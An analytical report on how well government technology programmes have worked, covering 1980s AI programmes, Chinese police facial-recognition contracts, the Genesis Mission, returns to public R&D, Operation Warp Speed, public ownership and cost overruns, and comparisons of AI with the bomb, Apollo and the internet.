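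Alvey's managers divided its money among about 200 joint projects between companies and universities, in chip-making, software engineering, expert systems and the design of easier-to-use computers.

### Why the programmes missed their targets

Both Japan and the United States paid for special computers just as ordinary ones were improving quickly. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, a special machine that starts out ten times faster loses its lead in five years. Its designers then have to develop a new one, while makers of ordinary computers can spread the cost of each new design over millions of customers. By 1992, few buyers had reason to choose a Japanese machine that ran unfamiliar software.

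Strategic Computing also depended on too many things going right. The driverless vehicle needed new chips, a parallel computer that used them, vision software to run on it and a planner that could use the software's output. If a project needs four parts and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being ready on time, the project has only a 6 percent chance of finishing on time. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, needed only one of its rival methods to work.

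The deepest problem was expert systems themselves. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions the massive amounts of "common sense" knowledge they would have needed. A medical program has rules about spots and fevers but no concept of a patient. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat used to joke that such a program might diagnose a rusty car with measles. Programmers could add rules to prevent each mistake, but they could never list everything that people take for granted.

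Private companies made the same mistake. Several American firms sold special computers for running AI programs, and their market collapsed in 1987 when cheaper machines could match them. But government money probably made that bubble larger, because companies and laboratories working for DARPA had been among the firms' main customers.

Two of the three government programmes were reactions to the first, so the three were not independent attempts. All three backed systems built on hand-written knowledge, so their results were disappointing at about the same time. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, dismissed expert systems as clever programming and cut their funding sharply.

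### What outlasted them

The driverless vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour by 1987, but it had trouble with shadows and mud, and DARPA soon cancelled it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who had been part of the same programme continued developing driverless vehicles. In 1995 a computer steered their minivan for 98 percent of a journey across the United States, while people worked the pedals. DARPA later ran races for driverless cars, and Google hired many of the best competitors to start the project that became Waymo. Public money also paid for driverless research without the Pentagon's backing. In 1987 a van built at a German military university drove itself along an empty motorway at more than 90 kilometres an hour.

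Speech recognition also advanced. DARPA made the researchers it funded test their programs on the same recordings, which showed which methods worked. Statistical methods, which learn from examples of speech, beat hand-written rules. IBM had pioneered these methods in the 1970s with its own money, so companies would probably have made this progress without DARPA, but the public tests helped good ideas spread faster.

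The best-known product of earlier government AI programmes was DART, a program for planning military transport that grew out of DARPA's AI research. The US armed forces used it in the 1991 Gulf War to schedule up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time. DARPA's director said that it had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. No independent auditor has confirmed this, and the director had an obvious reason to claim it.

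In Japan and Britain, the programmes' main legacy was the people they trained and employed. Japanese companies lent young engineers to the Fifth Generation project for a few years, and the engineers returned with experience of parallel computing. The Alvey programme gave British AI researchers steady work again after the cuts that followed the Lighthill report. These gains are real but hard to value, because many of the same people would have learned something useful in another job.

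The three programmes contributed little to the method that eventually succeeded, training large neural networks. Hinton and two colleagues published their influential 1986 paper on the method with support from a private foundation and a small US Navy research office. Hinton moved to Canada the next year, partly because he disliked depending on American military money, and Canadian public grants supported his work when most experts thought it unpromising. This supports Sah and Stiglitz's argument that unfamiliar ideas do best when any one of several funders can approve them.

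Public money therefore made a large difference to early AI, mostly through long-term grants, while the big programmes with fixed targets achieved less than they promised. None of the three did much direct harm, largely because their most ambitious systems never worked well enough to use. These programmes can't show how government involvement affects the harms of AI that works.

### Police contracts and commercial software in China

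Facial recognition works, and the Chinese police are among its largest buyers. Companies that analyse surveillance video for the police usually get access to huge numbers of images, which they can use to train their software. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could handle at least 30 million facial images. Such companies can then use the improved software, or what they learned from building it, in products for shops and offices.

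In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested how much government contracts help facial-recognition firms develop new products. They identified 7,837 such firms in China and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the firms' names. They then counted each firm's new products in the government's software register and trained a program to sort the products by intended customer.

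Firms that win police contracts may already be better than other firms, so the economists compared winners with each other. They called a contract "data-rich" if the local authorities had bought more surveillance cameras per person than the median prefecture (an area the size of a large county), and "data-scarce" if they had bought fewer. They then compared how firms' output changed after a first contract of each type.

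Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, a gain of 20 percent on their earlier output. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 0.8 to 2.9 products. The firms with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government use, so work for the police did not crowd out commercial work. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference.

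Firms with data-scarce contracts also increased their commercial output, by about 5.8 products over the three years. The increase for firms with data-rich contracts was about 7.7, so the extra data explains only a quarter of their increase. Money, experience and a better reputation could account for much of the rest, though growing firms may also have been more likely to win contracts. Minor and major products are also counted equally.

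### How unrest fed both surveillance and innovation

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how the police used the technology. They added data from news reports on 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts.

Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents in a quarter, led police to sign roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations). The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter.

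Unrest and police purchases could have risen together for another reason, such as a local economic crisis, so the economists also used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can determine whether a crowd gathers in a particular city that day. A storm shouldn't otherwise affect which software the police buy months later. Unrest that the weather helped to explain had an even larger effect on purchases of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

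Weather that favours unrest provided a test of whether the technology suppressed protest. The effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller where police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial-recognition contracts, and at least half smaller where they had also bought many cameras. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the results probably don't just reflect richer or better-run cities.

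The evidence that unrest fell is the weakest. In two of the four main versions of the test, the reduction is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. News reports of protest are also incomplete because the country censors its press, although the economists found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which censors treat differently.

Contracts that followed unrest also helped the firms. Within two years of its first such contract, a firm had released about ten more products than it otherwise would have (49 percent more), about five of them for commercial customers. These firms became roughly three times as likely to start exporting, but exporting was so rare that this estimate is based on few deals.

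The size of the gain is uncertain. Firms with police contracts released about ten more products than firms that won contracts from other public bodies in the same places. When the economists adjusted for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to about four, and in one version it was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this adjustment removes part of the true effect, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. This is reasonable, but it means some of the gain may have come from large contracts rather than anything special about police work.

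These studies most directly support the amplification claim in AI. One policy, buying facial recognition for the police, increased both useful commercial software and political repression, and each reinforced the other. Unrest led to purchases, and the purchases paid for better software, which the police could then buy.

Police contracts signed in quiet periods raised commercial output by about as much as those that followed unrest, so the benefit did not depend on repression as such. The police still mattered a great deal because they held the images, and contracts with other public bodies appear to have helped companies less. A government that wanted the commercial benefit without the surveillance would have to offer companies other valuable data.

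Nobody can say whether the benefit or the harm grew more, because software for shops and protests that never took place can't be measured in the same unit. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that the contracts hurt rival firms in facial recognition, but they studied only that field, so they could not tell whether the contracts drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI.

### The Genesis Mission's first year

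The Genesis Mission, the American government's largest current AI programme for science, is much more like the efforts of the 1980s. It began in November 2025 and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. A doubling of scientific productivity is much harder to verify than a Moon landing, so the mission's supporters and critics may still disagree in 2035 about whether it succeeded.

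Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to AI models and other help. Pledges like these can overstate what companies spend, because a company may value free access to its models at the normal price even if providing it costs much less.

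In July officials chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, or about one in 18 (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Further awards in October brought the first year's total to 297 projects. They included $159 million for 12 larger projects, an average of about $13 million each (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). One team will simulate an experimental fusion reactor, and another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. The Department of Energy also announced $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

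So far the mission has mainly launched its shared platform and selected its teams. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs it, says the teams behind the larger projects have already shown what AI can do for science. But the October announcement describes their plans, and most teams have had only a few months to carry them out. The department could eventually learn a lot by comparing the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, since the two should be similar in quality.

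People also dispute whether Genesis has added to research or taken money from it. According to Zhang, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. In July the White House's science adviser had published a report urging the government to move research money away from universities, towards individual scientists and systems designed for AI. The report shows that some officials wanted such a shift, but not that Genesis took the money.

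Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November proposed at most $467.8 million for work related to Genesis. Meanwhile, the department was operating at the previous year's funding level. Under a fixed budget, extra money for Genesis has to come from something else. If a project replaces equally good research, its net benefit is only what AI adds to the work.

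Even the full sum is small compared with what AI companies spend. OpenAI spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to the news site The Information. The Senate's proposed budget for a year of Genesis would cover less than two weeks of that spending. In the 1960s the US government paid for most of the country's AI research, but it now relies on companies to lend it their models.

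The comparison is slightly unfair, because Genesis applies AI to science and does not need to pay for training the most advanced models. Small amounts of public money can also matter a lot when they produce something that companies need but have little reason to make and share. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, on a public archive of protein structures that governments had supported for decades. The expanded RNA database could be similarly useful if other researchers are free to use it.

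## What do larger samples show about public money and public ownership?

The public archive behind AlphaFold was very valuable, but a few successes can't show what public money achieves on average. So economists have studied hundreds of budget changes, facilities and projects together, including many little-known ones. Public research has a much better record than public attempts to create an industry, and the evidence on public ownership is mixed.

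### What public research returns

If Congress raises research budgets in a recession and the economy then recovers, the research may seem to have caused the recovery. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to avoid this mistake by finding out why Congress had changed each budget. (R&D is research and development.)

The latest version of the study, from December 2025, covers five agencies that account for about 90 percent of federal research spending: the Defense and Energy departments, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. Between 1947 and 2019, these agencies had 257 significant budget changes, meaning rises of at least 5 percent or cuts of at least 2.5 percent. The economists read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find the motive for each change. They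 excluded 46 that responded to short-term economic conditions, such as the extra money for the NIH in the 2009 stimulus, and kept those with other motives, such as the response to Sputnik and President Nixon's "war on cancer".

Officials might also spend more on research when a promising technology is already on its way. To allow for this, Fieldhouse and Mertens controlled for past productivity, private research and the share prices of innovative industries, which tend to rise when investors expect a breakthrough.

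Fieldhouse and Mertens found that business productivity barely changed for several years after Congress gave more money to nondefence research, then rose slowly. An increase large enough to raise the government's total stock of research by 1 percent left productivity about 0.2 percent higher after 15 years. Part of that gain came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the same period. After removing that part, they estimated the return on nondefence research at 140 to 210 percent.

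A return of 150 percent means that an extra dollar of research raises the country's output by $1.50 a year. This figure follows from the study's other estimates. The stock of nondefence research has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, and adding 1 percent to it directly raises output by about 0.06 percent. In an economy that produces $10,000 a year, the stock is worth $390, so adding 1 percent costs $3.90 and raises yearly output by about $6, or about $1.54 for each dollar.

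The gain recurs until the knowledge goes out of date. If it starts after ten years and then fades by 15 percent a year, it would still be worth about $3.70 for each dollar spent, at a discount rate of 7 percent a year.

The range of 140 to 210 percent is less certain than it looks, because the sample contains only a few separate 15-year periods. Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge that estimates over such long periods can seem too precise. The figure is also an average, so an additional dollar of funding might earn less. It leaves out both the lives saved by medical research and any harm done by new technologies. It can therefore show that public money increases benefits, but not whether harms grow with them.

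NASA received most of the extra nondefence money, but Kantor and Whalley found no productivity gain near Apollo's contractors. They compared counties, so they could have missed benefits that reached the whole country. However, NASA's budget also peaked while American productivity was growing quickly for many reasons, and no set of controls can rule all of them out.

If the estimates are even roughly right, the United States spends too little on research. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised large increases in research funding without guaranteeing the money. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) estimates that fully funding those increases would raise US productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more.

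### Does defence research help the wider economy?

Fieldhouse and Mertens could not find a reliable return on defence research. Their estimates varied greatly between versions of the analysis. Secrecy may stop civilian companies from using the results, and defence agencies spend more on developing particular products than on basic science. The benefits may also take more than 15 years to appear. GPS, for example, took roughly three decades to come into everyday use.

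Defence research could hold civilian industry back by hiring engineers whom companies need, which economists call crowding out. It could also help civilian industry, for example by paying for a laboratory that makes further private projects worthwhile. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tested which happens, using data on 26 industries in the OECD's mostly rich member countries over 23 years, and on French companies from 1980 to 2015.

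Wars and elections change defence budgets for reasons largely unrelated to any one industry, but the changes affect aerospace far more than textiles. Economists used this difference to separate the effect of public money from other influences. They found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research. In American aerospace, about $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 led to another $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents for each public dollar. Companies in the same industry abroad also did more research.

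The effect on productivity was much smaller. American defence research grew by a third in the three years after the attacks of September 2001. Moretti and colleagues estimate that this raised yearly productivity growth by only 0.005 percentage points. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that companies did more research after defence budgets rose, but that the increase later reversed. Defence research therefore probably doesn't crowd out private research, but its overall return is unknown. This is a large gap, because defence made up 57 percent of US government research spending in 2016.

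Military research during the Second World War had much clearer benefits. The Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. This research produced advances in radar, computing and rockets, enabled mass production of penicillin, and began the work that led to the atomic bomb. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind almost one in eight American patents.

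*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compares fields of technology in different counties by how much wartime research each received. Before the war, patenting followed similar trends in all of them. By 1970, the places and fields with the most wartime research were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those with none. Later federal money helped, but the growth didn't depend on it, because new companies and inventors kept moving in.

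Some of that growth could have come at the expense of other American cities. Gross and Sampat addressed this by comparing countries, and found that American inventors pulled ahead of foreign ones in the technologies the United States had funded during the war. That comparison probably overstates the programme's effect, since several of the main rival countries were rebuilding bombed cities. Still, the long delay fits the idea that defence research can take decades to produce benefits.

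### The dispute over the "entrepreneurial state"

The economist Mariana Mazzucato draws on such histories in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) to argue more broadly that governments take risks that private investors avoid, and that they create new markets as well as correcting the failures of existing ones. The best-known example is the iPhone, whose GPS, internet connection, touchscreen and voice recognition all grew out of publicly funded research. Mazzucato also thinks the public should share in the profits, much as it would if AI companies gave equity to the government.

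The economist Deirdre McCloskey and the political theorist Alberto Mingardi replied in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that officials who paid for navigation satellites weren't trying to make a better telephone, and that companies did the hard work of finding out what customers wanted. Tracing a successful product's history backwards is also a flawed method, because governments fund so much research that almost any modern device will have some of it in its past, and because the method misses research that led nowhere.

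The free-market Cato Institute's *R&D Boondoggle* makes a more practical objection, that a public programme can have an impressive list of successes and still add very little. The programme's supporters may try to avoid visible failures, and its managers may find it hard to reject a proposal for being "too good", but the proposals most likely to succeed are often those that companies would have paid for anyway.

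The complaint about tracing successes backwards doesn't apply to Fieldhouse and Mertens's results, because they counted all significant budget changes, whether the research succeeded or failed. Most of those changes were for research with a particular goal, such as reducing deaths from cancer or reaching the Moon, so the high returns don't come only from curiosity-driven research. Mazzucato's argument about the value of public research is stronger than her critics'.

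Critics have a stronger case when they doubt that officials can choose commercial products, but they can overstate this too. Since 1980, Congress has encouraged the national laboratories to patent their inventions and license them to companies. *Reinventing public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001) found that the laboratories had gradually caught up with research universities in patents per dollar of research, although many people had considered the effort a failure.

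### Six attempts to create an industry

Cohen, Noll and colleagues studied six US programmes that tried to develop commercially useful technology in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991). Linda Cohen gave the journalist Michaud a verdict on them in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*.

| Programme | Aim | Cohen's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Communications satellites | Relay calls and broadcasts | Paid off handsomely |
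| Photovoltaics | Electricity from sunlight | Technical success, but no large industry yet |
| Supersonic transport | An airliner faster than sound | Failure |
| Space shuttle | A reusable spacecraft | Failure |
| Breeder reactor | A reactor that makes more fuel than it uses | Failure |
| Synthetic fuels | Substitutes for oil and natural gas | Failure |

The four programmes failed because the government did not change them when the evidence became unfavourable. Cohen didn't call a programme a failure just because nobody could sell its product. Research tests whether something will work, and a negative result can be useful.

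The breeder reactor shows how this happened. In the 1960s experts expected demand for electricity to keep growing fast and uranium to run short, so a reactor that made its own fuel seemed essential. By 1975 both forecasts were clearly wrong. The government nevertheless spent another eight years trying to build a demonstration plant at Clinch River in Tennessee. As the estimated cost grew, officials cut the basic research that might have improved a later breeder reactor. Companies all over the country had contracts for the plant, which gave many members of Congress a reason to protect it.

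The synthetic fuels programme had similar problems. Regulation's *New Technology Policy* puts the waste at $3 billion and quotes Cohen and Noll's judgement that the programme "had a quality of madness to it". Politicians lost interest in alternatives to oil when its price fell.

One success in six is not necessarily a bad record. Investors in new companies often do no better and still make money, because they stop funding failures. Suppose that each of six projects costs 1 to try and another 9 to finish, and that only one will work. An investor who drops the other five after the trial spends 15 in total, while a government that finishes all six spends 60. If the successful project is worth 30, the investor gains 15 and the government loses 30.

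Cohen's verdict on photovoltaics also needs revising. Solar panels are now among the cheapest sources of electricity, partly because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. Nobody can say exactly how much the early American programme contributed, but anyone who judged it in 1991 would have missed most of the benefit.

Even successful programmes can struggle to keep their funding. Cohen and Noll (1995) warned in *Privatizing Public Research* that failures weaken political support for commercial research, and that successes create opposition from companies that lose business to the new technology.

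### Why Operation Warp Speed did better

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to develop and produce vaccines against COVID-19. The health and defence departments ran it together and had committed roughly $18 billion by the end of the year. They backed six vaccines based on three technologies, and paid companies to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

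Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years. Companies had released about 64 million doses by January 2021, far short of the programme's target of 300 million. The United States eventually authorised four of the six vaccines.

COVID-19 vaccines had very large benefits, though estimates differ widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that the vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that they had prevented about 2.5 million deaths from 2020 to 2024.

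Warp Speed was only partly responsible for this. Pfizer, which made the first vaccine with the German company BioNTech, took no US government money for development, although it accepted a $1.95 billion government order. Without Warp Speed, at least one vaccine would probably have arrived at about the same time, but with fewer doses and fewer alternatives. Even a short delay would have meant many more deaths, because the disease was killing about 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021.

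The programme avoided the main weakness of Clinch River because its managers learned within months which vaccines worked. Each company tested its vaccine on tens of thousands of volunteers. Officials could let one vaccine fail because they had backed five others. The government had also promised to buy the vaccines, whereas synthetic fuels could sell only if oil stayed expensive. Most of the vaccine makers knew roughly how to proceed because they were building on decades of publicly funded research.

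Like the nuclear industry, the manufacturers had legal protection from most lawsuits. But a separate agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decided whether the vaccines were safe. In October 2020, despite resistance from the White House, the FDA insisted that trials provide safety data on at least half of their participants for about two months after vaccination. The FDA thus kept its judgement separate from the programme's deadline, which the Atomic Energy Commission had failed to do for reactors.

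Warp Speed is only one programme, and people discuss it because it succeeded. The emergency also removed many of the usual political obstacles. Its methods will be hardest to copy for technologies that have no quick, decisive test.

### Do public plants break the rules more often?

Governments also own power stations, hospitals and waterworks, which have to obey many of the same rules as private ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) gives several reasons to expect public managers to obey these rules less than private managers do. A company can often raise its prices to pay for new equipment, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to fund it. A fine on a public agency takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect, and a regulator can't realistically close a city's only water supply.

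Public agencies can also ask politicians to change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, wanted to build a dam that environmental law blocked. It lost in court, then won an exemption from Congress.

Konisky and Teodoro studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the US Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for differences between facilities, such as size and the income of the surrounding area.

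| Type of violation | Difference at public facilities | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Air, any violation | 1 percentage point more likely in a year | 9% |
| Air, serious violation | 1 percentage point more likely in a year | 20% |
| Water, health standards | 0.02 more violations a year | 14% |
| Water, testing and reporting | 0.18 more violations a year | 29% |

The differences are all in the same direction, but most are small in absolute terms. The gap was clearest in testing and reporting. This matters because testing and reporting depend mostly on management, whereas a polluted river can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility.

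Regulators were also about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke the air rules. They seemed slightly less likely to take other formal action against public facilities, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Public hospitals and utilities may have harder jobs, since they often serve places that companies avoid, and adjusting for local income may not fully account for this. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant. The evidence therefore suggests modestly more harm under public ownership, at least where public and private facilities do similar work. Because it comes from routine violations, it can't show whether public owners are more likely to cause a disaster.

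### What happened when American reactors changed hands

For decades, American reactors belonged to utilities, and regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. Most of these utilities were private, but they had little reason to return a reactor to service quickly, because customers usually paid for the replacement power. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that earned money only when they had electricity to sell.

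*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that the reactors' operating performance improved by 10 percent, mainly because they spent less time shut down. American reactors produce about 800 terawatt-hours a year, so a 10 percent gain at half of them would be about 40 terawatt-hours. At Our World in Data's death rates for each fuel, that extra electricity would save about 1,000 lives a year if it replaced coal and about 120 if it replaced gas.

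Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't and found that safety improved after the sales. Some people had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to keep their reactors running.

That improvement is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data on emergency shutdowns, a common measure of reactor safety. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither found that safety got worse, but emergency shutdowns are only a rough guide to the risk of a meltdown.

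Most of the sellers were already private, so these sales did not test state ownership against private ownership. They do show that an owner's incentives can matter a great deal even when ownership stays private. The reactors had the same federal safety regulator before and after the sales, so the results are not evidence that competition would be safe without one.

### Do public projects vary more than private ones?

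The spread hypothesis predicts that government programmes will have more extreme results than private ones. Cost is the easiest outcome to compare across many projects. A team led by Benjamin Sovacool at Boston University gathered data on 662 energy projects in 83 countries. Hurley, writing for the university, reports that more than 60 percent went over budget and the average project cost 40 percent more than planned.

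Cost overruns varied widely by type of project. On average, nuclear plants cost 102.5 percent, or $1.56 billion, more than planned. Solar farms and transmission lines did best and often came in under budget. Projects above 1,561 megawatts had a much higher risk of overruns. According to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025), the sample includes only fairly large projects, such as power plants above 1 megawatt, so it leaves out solar panels on home rooftops.

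Hurley's account doesn't compare public with private owners, and a simple comparison could badly mislead if the two build different kinds of projects. Suppose that all projects have the same budget, and that nuclear plants always cost twice their budget while solar farms always meet theirs, whoever builds them. A government that builds eight nuclear plants and two solar farms will go over budget by 80 percent. A company that builds two nuclear plants and eight solar farms will go over by 20 percent. The government's overrun is four times as large, even though ownership has no effect on costs.

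*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) offers a more direct comparison, using data on 5,392 computer projects completed between 2002 and 2014. US government agencies supplied about half the data in response to freedom of information requests, and companies volunteered the rest. The table covers the projects with a known sector and overrun.

| | Private | Public |
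|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 1,748 | 2,759 |
| Median planned cost | $0.4 million | $1.7 million |
| Actual cost divided by planned cost: median | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Standard deviation | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Largest | 280 | 240 |

The typical project in both sectors cost about what its managers had planned. The average was higher in the public sector, but the standard deviations were almost the same, which seems to count against the spread hypothesis.

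However, a standard deviation is a poor measure of these projects, because a few extreme cases dominate it. The largest overrun came from a project with a budget of $1,500 that cost $425,000. A calculation from the figures in the table shows that removing the worst project in each sector, two out of more than 4,500 in total, would lower the private standard deviation from 8.2 to about 4.8 and the public one from 8.9 to about 7.7. The sectors would then look quite different instead of similar.

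Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that large overruns follow a power law, in which extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Under the power law they fitted, if 100 projects cost at least twice their budget, about 41 of them will cost at least four times their budget and 12 at least ten times. This power law has no finite variance, so the measured standard deviation does not approach a stable value as researchers add more projects.

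Comparing the shape of the curves makes more sense, and here the researchers found no statistically significant difference between US government projects and company projects. On this evidence, public computer projects are no more prone to extreme overruns than private ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns arise when many parts of a system depend on one another, so that a fault in one part spreads to the rest, which can happen whether the owner is public or private.

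Missing projects could have hidden a real difference in either direction. Only 29 of the 367 companies that the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those with good records were probably more willing, which would make the private sector look better than it is. The data also leave out cancelled projects. If governments are slower than companies to give up on failing projects, as Cohen's cases suggest, more of their worst projects will be completed and therefore appear in the data.

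The data also can't separate the effect of ownership from that of project type. Public projects were larger, and the comparison of overruns did not match them with private projects of the same size and kind. A convincing test would match them this way and include the cancelled projects, but neither Sovacool's team nor Flyvbjerg's has published one. The growth records of autocracies and democracies are flawed but remain the better evidence for the spread hypothesis.

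Even a perfect study of overruns would measure only costs, and an expensive project can still be worth having. The Sydney Opera House, built by an Australian state government, cost about 14 times its original budget, but few people in Sydney would now rather have the money.

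## How closely does AI resemble the technologies that governments built before?

Past state programmes can guide AI policy only if they were fairly typical and AI is fairly similar to what they built. Neither condition fully holds. The best-known programmes are few and unusual, and AI differs from all the technologies they built in who pays for it and how easily people can copy it.

### Why famous cases exaggerate

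Studying only famous programmes can make government results look more variable than they are. Suppose those results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and historians write only about programmes that fall more than 20 from the average. They will write about roughly 5 percent of programmes, whose results will have a standard deviation of about 24. Anyone who compared these with ordinary private projects would conclude that government more than doubles the spread of results, even if public and private projects varied equally.

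A fair sample of state technology programmes would include many like Britain's Alvey programme, which few people now remember and which did neither great good nor great harm.

Even a larger sample would not show what would have happened if governments had acted differently. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Some of these works acknowledge that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that nuclear weapons were invented only once. The best substitutes are technologies that several governments handled differently, such as biological weapons and the internet, but those governments also differed in many other ways.

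### How often the US government takes control

Counting cases systematically is one way to rely less on famous ones. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important innovations from 1886 to 2023 that might resemble AGI. It covers technologies with uses across the economy, ambitious goals that scientists deliberately pursued, and inventions with both civilian and military uses. The table shows how often the US government controlled these innovations, meaning it could make at least half of the important decisions about their development and use. Some cases count only in part, so the totals aren't all whole numbers.

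| Innovations | Number | Share under US government control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 35% |
| In other years | 12 | 19% |
| Cost the equivalent of over $1 billion today | 8 | 38% |
| Cost less | 19.5 | 24% |

Frontier AI is expensive, so the expensive innovations may be a better guide to it. Giving them three times as much weight raises the overall rate to 31 percent.

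These numbers are very rough because there are so few cases. The true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 47 percent, and the gap between wartime and peacetime could easily be due to chance. Reclassifying one costly project would change the 38 percent figure to 25 or 50 percent.

Critics also object that the labels are too loose. The aeroplane counts as private because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, although American aircraft makers worked mainly for the armed forces during the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also counts as private, although the US government started the Human Genome Project and paid for much of it. If the label depends on who first invented a technology, AI is already private, and later government involvement would not change that.

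Both of these examples understate the government's role, and relabelling them would raise the overall rate to about 35 percent. One defence of mixing early inventions with finished products is that nobody knows which stage of development will matter most for AGI, but this is less reassuring because both errors run in the same direction.

Even a perfect count would only help predict who will make the decisions about AGI, not whether those decisions will do more good than harm, because the list doesn't record results. The higher rates for wartime and costly projects fit the earlier point that governments seek out technologies that already look important.

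### AI beside three earlier technologies

| | Nuclear weapons | Apollo | Internet | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who led at the start | Academic physicists, then the US Army | NASA | ARPA and universities | Universities, then companies |
| Who paid | Governments | US government | US government, then companies | First mostly governments, now mostly companies |
| Goal | A working bomb | A person on the Moon and back by 1970 | Let computers share resources | No agreed test of success |
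| Ease of copying | Very hard | Very hard | Easy for the rules, harder for the cables | Easy once someone has trained a model |
| Who uses it | Nine countries' armed forces | A few astronauts | Most of the world | Consumers, companies and governments |
| Pace of change | Fast at first, then slow | Fast until the landing | Stable rules, fast-changing services | New leading models every few months |

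The internet is probably the closest match overall, because it also spread through the whole economy and passed from public to private funding. But AI is more like the atomic bomb in how much it costs to build, since only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, whereas nobody had to spend billions of dollars to add a new service to the internet.

### Who is paying now

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Most of this is for AI infrastructure such as data centres and chips. The total is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

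The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year at their peaks. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) expected that private companies would effectively be unable to afford an AGI project on that scale. The same share of GDP is now around $100 billion, and Amazon alone expects to spend more than twice that this year.

The Manhattan Project raised American spending on atomic bombs from almost nothing. A government that spent $100 billion a year on AI would add about 14 percent to what these four companies already spend. The lesson that states can make a technology possible by paying for it therefore applies much less to AI than to the bomb.

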